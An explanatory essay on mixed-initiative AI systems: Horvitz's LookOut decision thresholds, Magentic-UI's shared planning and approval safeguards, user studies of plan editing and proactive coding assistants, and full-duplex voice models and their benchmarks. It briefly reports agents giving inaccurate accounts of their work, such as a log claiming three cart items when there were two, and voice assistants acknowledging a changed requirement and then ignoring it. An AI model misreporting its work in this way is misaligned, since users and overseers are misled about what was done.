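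## Sharing the initiative: from LookOut to Magentic-UI

In a mixed-initiative design, the person and the program can each start the work, and either can pause, question or take it over without waiting for a final report. The idea is decades older than today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for such designs and illustrates them with LookOut, a Microsoft research program that offered to schedule meetings from email.

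When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. If it acted, it worked out the date, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. If the message gave no clear time, LookOut showed the relevant week instead of guessing an hour. A wrong guess was easy to correct because the user was already near the right place in the calendar.

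### Acting, asking or staying silent

LookOut could create the appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz chooses between these by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of an option is:

p × (value if the user wants the action) + (1 − p) × (value if the user doesn't)

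The program picks the option with the highest result. The values in this example are invented, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1 |

Silence is ideal when the user wants nothing, but otherwise leaves them to do the job by hand. Asking is never ideal, because the user has to answer, but it is never terrible either. The expected utilities are:

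- Act: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- Ask: 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p
- Stay silent: 0.4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Asking is better than staying silent when 0.7 + 0.1p > 1 − 0.6p, so p must be above 0.3/0.7 (about 0.43). Acting is better than asking when p > 0.7 + 0.1p, so p must be above 0.7/0.9 (about 0.78). The program should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.43, ask when p is between 0.43 and 0.78, and act when p is above 0.78.

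Suppose the user is away from the computer, which lowers the utility of asking by 0.1 in both cases. The expected utility of asking falls to 0.6 + 0.1p, and asking is the best option only when p is between 0.57 and 0.67. If the reduction is 0.14 instead, asking is never the best option, and the program should switch directly from silence to action at p = 0.625. An agent may therefore be right to ask when the user is present but to decide for itself, with the same uncertainty, when the user is away.

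The thresholds also depend on the user's circumstances. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help. If that lowers the value of failing to help from 0.4 to 0.2, asking becomes worthwhile once p reaches 0.33. A user who is concentrating on something else loses more from an unwanted action, so the program should be more certain before it acts. LookOut let users set the values themselves, or just the two thresholds.

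The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Horvitz initially trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only one in ten messages in a real inbox is relevant, a classifier trained on an even mix will overestimate p unless something corrects for the difference. An estimate of 0.8 would then correspond to a true probability of about 0.31. With the values above, LookOut would create an appointment when it should have done nothing. It could reduce such errors by continuing to learn from the user's own email.

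LookOut also delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading the message. To set the delay, Horvitz recorded how long several users read a message before scheduling anything, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point.

### How Magentic-UI divides the work

Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, applies the same idea to agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied users of this agent. A lead model called the Orchestrator makes a plan and assigns the steps to other agents. It treats the user as another member of the team, so it can also assign steps to them (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

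The user and the Orchestrator begin by planning together. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then lists the steps in plain language, which the user can edit, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. Editing the plan can help even when the request is clear. If the plan for buying a Surface laptop charger is to search Amazon, for example, the user might change it because they know that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger.

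Once the work starts, the user and the agent can pass control back and forth. The user can pause the agent, use its browser directly (to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, for example), and then let it continue. The Orchestrator can hand a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA. If the plan stops working, the Orchestrator writes a new one, which the user must also approve.

The system has a separate safeguard for risky actions. The developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so another model judges each click. In Horvitz's terms, the safeguard is based on how bad an unwanted action would be, with little weight given to how likely the user is to want it. The system may therefore ask for approval of something the user has plainly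 requested.

At the end, the user gets an answer along with the agent's steps and screenshots, and can ask follow-up questions. Magentic-UI also lets people run several tasks at once and marks the ones that need attention.

Magentic-UI has no numerical threshold for interrupting the user. The Orchestrator follows a short written description, under which it should try the other agents before asking for help. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording through informal use because they had no data on the right moments to interrupt. This is a weakness of the design, but LookOut's problem was much easier because it involved recognizing one kind of request in one kind of text, whereas a general agent would need a value of p for almost anything a user might want.

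### A simulated user with the answer at hand

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether help from simulated users improves results on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require browsing, reading files and running code. The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model, and the other was also GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each task.

| | Tasks solved (%) | Tasks in which the agent asked for help (%) |
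|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3 | – |
| User played by a stronger model | 42.6 | 4.3 |
| User with a human-written plan | 51.9 | 10 |

The researchers conclude that even light feedback could greatly improve an agent's performance. But the simulated user also supplied a final answer whenever Magentic-UI failed to produce one. The simulated user with the written plan did this in 18% of tasks, and the plans often contained the correct answer. If it passed on the plan's answer in those cases, that alone could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained.

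The share of tasks in which the agents asked for help also understates the user's work. The simulated user gave feedback on plans before the agents started, and a person would have to read those plans to do the same.

Mozannar and colleagues' experiment shows that agents can benefit from good advice, but it is weak evidence about how much ordinary users would help. They call their result a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real user can step in at any time without being asked. But a real user must first notice that something is wrong, and usually has no correct solution to compare with the agent's.

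### Twelve people with three tasks at once

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting a website's tuna appetizers in a file, and the calculation about aquarium passes. They gave the system a usability score of 74.58 out of 100. While 75% found it easy to use, only 41.7% wanted to use it often.

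Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the error counts from what appear to be the same sessions. Besides the ten wrong aquarium results, one of nine pizza orders and five of ten recipe lists were wrong. According to the log for the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart contained only two. Most of the wrong recipe lists came from the agent not scrolling far enough down a page.

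Being able to intervene didn't help people who hadn't noticed a problem, and some who noticed one let it pass. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another knew that one of the six recipes was missing but thought five was good enough.

People used the planning stage mostly to add preferences that the agent couldn't have known. They also wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get several questions at once. Half the participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a cart, though they wanted to approve actions such as payments. Some asked for a third choice besides approving or rejecting an action, and some wanted to change an earlier step and rerun the task from there.

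These comments are useful for improving the design, but they can't show whether shared control improved results, because nobody did the tasks without it.

### Plausible plans that are wrong

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) did make that comparison, in a larger experiment. In it, 248 people supervised an agent through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. One group could edit the agent's plans, a second could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed.

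In one of the flawed plans, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it would always skip a trade. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial, but 80% to 89% of those who couldn't edit the plan trusted it to produce the right outcome.

The plans looked orderly and covered most of what the user had asked for, which probably made them convincing. Across the three flawed plans, between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit them expected a correct outcome.

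That range exaggerates how badly people judged the plans, though. The researchers counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, even though the flawed plan for repaying a credit card led to a correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. They counted trust in the correct plan for a trip to Japan as good judgment, but that plan led to a correct result only 6% of the time because the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

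The share of correct results in each group shows where involvement helped:

| Correct results (%) | No involvement | Controls actions | Edits plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades (flawed plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| TV repair (flawed plan) | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flights (correct plan) | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
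| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Editing the plan helped with the currency trades, where the plan was flawed, and controlling the agent's actions helped with the trip, where the agent went wrong after planning. Even with that control, more than three-quarters of the participants who could have prevented the trip error ended up with a wrong result. On the alarm task, editing a plan that was already correct made the results worse. The differences between the averages are not statistically significant.

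The plan editor may have caused some of the damage. Participants used its delete button 394 times, more than its add and split buttons combined, and deleting a step also removed everything listed under it. Unlike users of Magentic-UI, they couldn't return to the plan after the agent had started. One participant suggested alternating between planning and testing instead. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that often failed even with a perfect plan, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The finding that people trusted plausible plans may generalize better.

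Participants with more control were less confident in the results. Those who could edit plans had less confidence in the planning, and those who controlled actions had less confidence in the execution. Editing plans also increased mental effort and frustration. By contrast, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned report made people more confident in wrong answers. Perhaps doing some of the work reminds people how much can go wrong, and reading a tidy account of finished work reassures them.

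Planning together might work better for people who know what a good plan looks like. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) put effort into the plan so they would have less to review and repair later. They divided the task into parts, wrote some of the code themselves to guide the agent, and asked it to justify choices such as using two classes in a program. These are the developers' own accounts, so they don't measure how much time the planning saved.

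People may also fail to notice when they stop checking. In a preliminary study with 12 participants, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people often didn't recognize at the time that they were supervising an AI less closely, though they could describe it afterward. If so, asking users is a poor way to find out whether they review an agent's plans.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. One remedy it discusses is for users to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Someone who had first written "buy euros" and "sell dollars" as separate actions might have noticed that the plan had room for only one. The paper also favors letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, so the user can judge related actions side by side.

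### Programming assistants that offer help unasked

Like LookOut, some programming assistants offer help without waiting for a request. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested one with 65 students, who each spent 20 minutes with it and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant. Both ran on GPT-4o. The proactive assistant waited for a pause in the student's typing, then listed a few suggestions, such as fixing a bug or adding a test. It made suggestions immediately if the student's program produced an error.

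The students' code passed 12% to 18% more test cases with proactive help, depending on the version of the assistant. Their preferences varied much more. Two versions waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions, and 80% and 90% of students preferred them to ordinary chat. A third version waited only 5 seconds and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three. It still improved students' results, but only 47% preferred it.

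However, the improvement may come from the proactive assistant's extra information rather than its initiative. It had access to the student's code and error messages, while the ordinary assistant had only what the student typed or pasted into the chat. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" for this reason. A fairer comparison would give both assistants the same information and let only one start the conversation.

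*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this comparison. Eighteen computer science students each completed three small projects with three versions of a GPT-4 assistant. The first version only responded to requests. The second could also start conversations and change code. The third could do the same, and it showed its position and activity with a cursor and a short status message.

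| | Responds only | Proactive | Proactive with visible activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to interpret a response (seconds) | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Rating for disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Students interpreted the proactive assistants' responses faster but didn't finish their projects significantly sooner. Pu and colleagues suggest that help is easier to understand when it arrives at the right time. The proactive messages may also have been faster to interpret because they contained less. In many of them, the assistant just acknowledged a finished piece of code and asked whether the student needed anything else.

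Students used 53% of the 398 unrequested interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They welcomed help most after a clear break in the work, such as running the program. Help was most disruptive while they were writing code, with about three times as many disruptions per interaction as during debugging. The assistant also treated comments in the code as instructions, though some students had written them as notes to themselves.

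Both research teams had to decide how to interpret a pause in typing. Chen and colleagues took it as a sign that the student was exploring ideas and would welcome suggestions. Pu and colleagues took it as a sign of low mental effort, but their participants said they were often thinking hard and wanted to solve the problem themselves before getting help. A pause is therefore poor evidence that a user wants something, and a program that treats it as strong evidence will overestimate p.

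Some students also felt they understood the code less and had less control over it. One said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt." That could matter when somebody later has to check or change the code.

### From the laboratory to everyday work

In the field study *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added a proactive assistant to a commercial code editor, and 15 professional developers used it for five days on their normal work. The assistant offered suggestions at three moments: after an ambiguous request to the editor's AI, after the developer rejected an AI edit, and after a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history.

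Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit and 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous request. After a rejected edit, they opened only 31% of 39 offers and dismissed 62%. One developer compared these offers to advertisements. After rejecting an edit, these developers seemed to want to be left alone more often than they wanted a better suggestion, so a program using Horvitz's rule should lower p after a rejection.

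Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant had started the conversation, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign of efficiency, but faster acceptance could also mean less careful checking. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable. The researchers didn't collect the code, for privacy reasons, so they couldn't tell whether the accepted suggestions improved it. The average times also exclude suggestions that developers rejected.

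Two-thirds of the participants said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster. Active use fell from 18 machines on the first day to 8 on the fifth, so the later results come from a smaller and perhaps more enthusiastic group.

### What an interruption costs

Recovering from an interruption can take much longer than reading the message. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover when interrupted during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security.

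Those figures can't apply to every unwanted message. Students in Pu and colleagues' study experienced roughly one disruption per project. If each disruption had taken up ten minutes, it would have filled more than half of the average project of about 17 minutes, and the proactive versions would have been clearly slower. A small exercise is easy to resume, but someone designing a large system may have to rebuild a complicated picture of it after an interruption.

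Task length is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent should ask questions. An agent has more to be unsure about in a long, difficult project, but interruptions may also disrupt the user most there. The agent can reduce the disruption by holding minor questions until the user commits code or runs a program, though it usually shouldn't wait that long to ask about the goal.

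## Models that listen while they speak

An assistant can save its questions for a good moment only if it can tell what the user is doing. A model in turn-based chat can't tell, because it receives no input between messages. Thinking Machines wants to replace turns with a continuous exchange, and in May 2026 it previewed TML-Interaction-Small, a model built for that purpose.

### The case against turns

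Thinking Machines argues that users can rarely specify everything they want and then walk away. Good results usually need someone who stays to clarify and give feedback. The company says people leave anyway because "the interface has no room for them". Turns limit how much of a person's knowledge and judgment reaches the model, and how much of the model's work the person can follow. The company compares this to settling a serious disagreement by email instead of in person.

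The first step of the argument is well supported. Liu and colleagues, for example, found incomplete instructions in real coding sessions. There is less evidence that the interface is what drives people away. Thinking Machines quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, without naming the model. The card reports that the model's benefits "were less clear" when people worked with it hands-on, and that some found it too slow. Long autonomous runs brought out more of its coding ability.

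Thinking Machines takes this as a sign that developers have neglected collaboration. But people may also step back because the model does well without them. Early testers told Anthropic that they could "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours. A faster model would remove the complaint about speed but wouldn't give those testers a reason to stay involved. Anthropic describes these observations as illustrative, so they can't settle the question.

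### From two seconds to 200 milliseconds

Full-duplex models, which take in new input while they produce output, began as small research projects. For *Beyond the Turn-Based Game*, Zhang and colleagues retrained a text model with 2.4 billion parameters on conversations cut into slices. Every two seconds, the model received the four to six words a person might say in that time, then produced either a few words or an "idle" token to stay silent. If the user said something during an answer, the model stopped and started a new one that took the addition into account. Its training data included conversations in which the user asks a question mid-answer and the assistant deals with it, then returns to its earlier point.

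Fourteen people talked to the duplex model through speech software and rated it from 1 to 7. It averaged 6.21 for responsiveness, compared with 3.43 for the original model, and 4.36 overall, compared with 3.29. The original was at a disadvantage because users had to wait for its spoken answer to end before they could say anything else. The duplex model scored lower for following instructions, at 4.50 compared with 5.14. It also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat graded by GPT-4, at 5.33 compared with 6.51. The researchers attribute the lower MT-Bench score mainly to its shorter replies, because GPT-4 tends to give longer ones higher scores. Xu and colleagues later replaced the time slices with parallel channels for input and output.

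TML-Interaction-Small also uses slices, but they last only 200 milliseconds and can contain audio, video and text. The model alternates between processing a slice of input and generating a slice of output in a single sequence, while the user experiences two streams running at once.

This sequence doesn't need a marker for the end of the user's turn. Most commercial voice systems use a separate, much simpler program to guess when the user has finished, usually by detecting silence. This program can mistake a pause to think for the end of a turn.

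Continuous input also lets the model speak when nobody has just spoken to it. Thinking Machines gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to count their push-ups. A turn-based voice system might say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because it is waiting for the user to speak again. Other examples are interrupting when the user says something wrong, or pointing out a bug as the user writes it.

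A model that has to respond within a fraction of a second can't reason for a minute first. Thinking Machines therefore uses two models. The interaction model keeps talking with the user while a background model reasons, searches the web and uses tools. Even the interaction model is large, with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. The company has larger models that are still too slow for live conversation.

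### One request through both models

Suppose a user asks aloud for a train that reaches Edinburgh by noon on Friday. The request would pass through the system roughly like this:

1. The sentence takes about three seconds, so the interaction model receives it in 15 slices. It can stay silent during this time or make a small sound of acknowledgment.
2. The interaction model tells the user that it is looking, and hands the search to the background model along with the whole conversation. If the user mentioned a bicycle earlier, the background model has that information too.
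3. During the search, the user adds that they can't leave before eight. The interaction model receives this at once and can confirm it, or ask whether the user minds changing trains.
4. The background model sends back results as it finds them. The interaction model works them into the conversation at a suitable moment instead of cutting the user off.

The third step is the hard one. The two models share their context, but Thinking Machines doesn't explain how a search already under way takes account of a new condition. The background model might adjust its search, or the interaction model might discard the unsuitable results. If neither happens, the user gets a quick acknowledgment of the new condition, then a suggestion for a half past six train that doesn't meet it.

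### What the company's tests measure

Thinking Machines compared its system with four rival models, two of which it ran at two levels of reasoning. These are the main results:

| Test | What it measures | TML-Interaction-Small | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1 | Delay before the model replies | 0.40 seconds | 0.57 to 2.14 seconds |
| FD-bench v1.5 | Reactions to interruptions, small acknowledgments, background speech and remarks meant for someone else | 77.8 | 39.0 to 54.3 |
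| FD-bench v3 | Correct use of tools after spoken requests with hesitations and self-corrections | 68.0% (with background model) | 48.0% to 58.0% |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Spoken conversations in which the model meets every requirement | 43.4% | 26.8% to 48.5% |
| BigBench Audio | Correct answers to spoken reasoning questions | 75.7% alone, 96.5% with background model | 71.3% to 96.6% |
| QIVD | Correct answers to questions that people ask aloud in a video | 54.0% | 41.2% to 59.0% |

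The lead is large on FD-bench v1.5, which plays recorded speech to the model and checks how it reacts. For instance, the model should stop for a real interruption but keep talking if the user just says "uh huh".

On BigBench Audio, the background model cut the error rate from 24.3% to 3.5%, which puts the system level with the best reasoning models. But the 0.40-second response time and the 96.5% accuracy come from different tests. Thinking Machines doesn't report how long users wait for an answer when the background model does the reasoning, and a quick first reply may not contain that answer.

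None of these tests involves a person trying to get something done, so they can't show whether people who talk with the model continuously write better documents, build better software or catch more errors than people who use ordinary chat. The company also wrote two tests of its own. One checks whether the model can speak at set times, such as reminding someone to breathe in and out every four seconds. The other checks whether it can speak at the right moment while the user is still talking, for example to supply a word whenever a language learner switches languages. Turn-based voice systems lack these useful abilities, but testing for them does little to support the company's claim about people being pushed out of their work.

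### GPT-Live and other releases since May

OpenAI brought the same division of labor to ChatGPT in July. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes harder questions to GPT-5.5 and keeps talking in the meantime. Unlike TML-Interaction-Small, it couldn't process live video at launch.

The largest reported gains are weak evidence for the benefits of listening while speaking. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-Live answered 75.2% of questions on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, compared with 0.7% for OpenAI's previous voice mode, which was turn-based. But GPT-Live hands its searches to GPT-5.5, and a turn-based voice model could do the same.

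The human ratings are more relevant. In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, raters preferred GPT-Live to the older voice mode 75.7% of the time. They judged qualities such as flow, interruptions and naturalness, so the ratings don't measure whether anyone got more done. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found in early tests that the model interrupted learners almost 80% less than Speak's earlier turn-based systems did, giving learners more time to think.

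Models that listen while they speak can still interrupt users. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two open full-duplex models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, replied sooner than commercial systems but interrupted users much more often. The commercial systems waited for a long silence before replying. The researchers reduced this trade-off between speed and interruptions by training a model to distinguish a finished thought from a hesitation, which suggests that good timing depends on training as well as on the format.

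OpenAI gave developers access to the full-duplex model in September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Developers can connect it to GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, so they can upgrade the reasoning model without changing the voice model. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Live‑1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full Duplex Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, the company's previous voice model for developers.

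Thinking Machines planned a limited preview of its interaction model, followed by a wider release later in 2026. Its main release since then is a different model, an open general-purpose one that Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced in July. The same source still said the company had "previewed" the interaction system. A smaller version of Inkling comes with a real-time voice and image demo, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026).

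### Hearing an interruption and revising the work

A model can stop speaking at the right moment and then carry on with the wrong answer. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests such as FD-bench v1.5 measure when a model yields and resumes, but not whether it reasons correctly afterward.

Their benchmark uses 200 spoken conversations. At a fixed time after the assistant starts to answer, the software interrupts with a change to the task, such as a smaller budget. Human reviewers then check the rest of the answer against a list of requirements written for that conversation, and the whole conversation counts as a failure if the answer misses any of them.

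| | Conversations passed (%) | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-realtime | 45.0 | 81.1 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 26.5 | 78.1 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 16.5 | 64.8 |

Modi and colleagues sort nearly all the failures into three types:

- Contextual inertia: the assistant acknowledges the change but doesn't apply it properly. One user ruled out caffeine, and the assistant accepted this and then recommended a drink that contained it.
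- Interruption amnesia: an earlier requirement gets lost. One assistant gave times in two time zones as requested, then stopped doing so after a second interruption.
- Objective displacement: the assistant handles the interruption and abandons the original task. One user who had asked for a comparison of regulations wanted an extra point flagged as well, and never got the comparison.

These mistakes are easy to miss because the assistant sounds attentive. A user who hears the assistant say it understood about the caffeine has less reason to check the recommendation.

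The researchers also took 48 conversations and gave the models the same information after a complete answer instead of during it. Failures fell from 92 to 55. Interruptions therefore seem to make the task harder, but about 60% of the failures remained without them. The models had trouble with changing instructions in general, much as text models do when users reveal or revise a task over several turns.

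Some of the drop may also come from how the researchers chose the conversations. A conversation went to human review only after a classifier flagged a failure in one model's interrupted answer. If the 48 conversations came from that set, a second attempt would probably have gone better even with the interruption. For the same reason, these systems probably fail less often in everyday use than the pass rates suggest.

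In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems in October, including GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Their benchmark has 4,691 cases, more than half of them from recordings of real conversations, and covers eight actions such as waiting, stopping and resuming after an interruption. For each action, one score measures how often a model does the right thing at the right moment. A second score measures how often its later behavior fits that action, counting only the cases where it first acted correctly.

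For example, a model might resume after 90% of interruptions and adapt its answer correctly in half of those cases. It would score 90% for resuming and 50% for adapting, although it did both after only 45% of interruptions. Dong and colleagues found that follow-through was weak across the 14 models they tested.

Neither benchmark includes GPT-Live or TML-Interaction-Small, so it is unclear whether the newest designs are better at revising their work. Their background models might help, since a reasoning model can reconsider the whole task. But the handoff is another place where a late change can get lost.

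### Steering a text agent

Coding agents with steering features, such as GitHub's and Replit's, already accept new instructions between steps. TML-Interaction-Small shortens the wait to a fifth of a second, but that makes little difference if the agent has already spent twenty minutes editing ten files for the wrong login system, because the user still needs it to go back and change them. GitHub's and Replit's help pages describe how a message reaches the model, but not how well the model then repairs its earlier work.

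Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) claims that developers optimize current agents to complete long tasks without taking in human feedback. It offers grants of $100,000 for research on interactivity. One suggested topic is how people can get live updates from an agent and steer it as it works.

Even when a voice model is full-duplex, the agent behind it may still work in ordinary turns. ChatGPT's desktop app now lets people coordinate agents by voice, and OpenAI has published sample code that connects GPT-Live-1 to Codex, its coding agent. In the sample, the application gives Codex the conversation so far, waits for its final response and passes that back to the voice model. The user can keep talking throughout, but nothing in the sample sends their later remarks to Codex before it finishes. OpenAI left out the code that manages the handoff, and a developer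 could write that code to let users steer Codex mid-task.

The sample also tells Codex to answer in two short spoken sentences. That suits a quick question about a project's code, which is all the sample allows because Codex has read-only access. If a developer used the same instruction for longer work, the user would have even less to check than with the brief written reports agents usually produce.

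### What turns are good for

Written turns give people time to read and think. A 1,000-word report would take six to nine minutes to hear at the 110 to 170 words a minute that Zhang and colleagues assume for speech. A reader can skim it, go back to a suspicious number or read it later. The improvement Speak reported comes from comparing one voice system with another, not with typed chat, where people can already take as long as they like to think.

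Turns also produce a clear record, which OpenAI found it still needed. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that ChatGPT's conversation display and parts of its analytics and safety systems still work with separate user and assistant messages. A server therefore has to divide GPT-Live's overlapping speech into turns, using partial transcripts and timing to infer whose turn it is. The newest message stays provisional, and the server can even change its judgment of who said it.

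The server has to decide which of the assistant's utterances become messages. An "mm hmm" usually shouldn't, but a substantive remark should. Deciding too early fragments the history, and waiting too long delays the transcript. The system keeps the assistant's displayed answers coherent even when the user spoke in the middle of them. That makes the transcript easier to read, but it may make it harder to work out what the assistant had already said when the user objected.

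The system card that Thinking Machines quotes gives another reason for time and good records. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview's mistakes could be subtler than those of earlier models and take longer to verify. It sometimes changed how existing code behaved in ways that weren't obvious, and its notes relied on details that readers didn't know. Several engineers said the bottleneck had moved from the model to their own ability to check its work and steer it.

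Continuous conversation might help users steer an agent, especially early on, when a quick objection can prevent hours of wasted work. It would help less with checking the agent's work, because finding a subtle change in a large program requires reading a stable version slowly. A product could offer live conversation while the user and the agent settle the goal, then a written report once there is work to inspect. GPT-Live-1 allows continuous conversation and can still detect turn boundaries for applications that need them.
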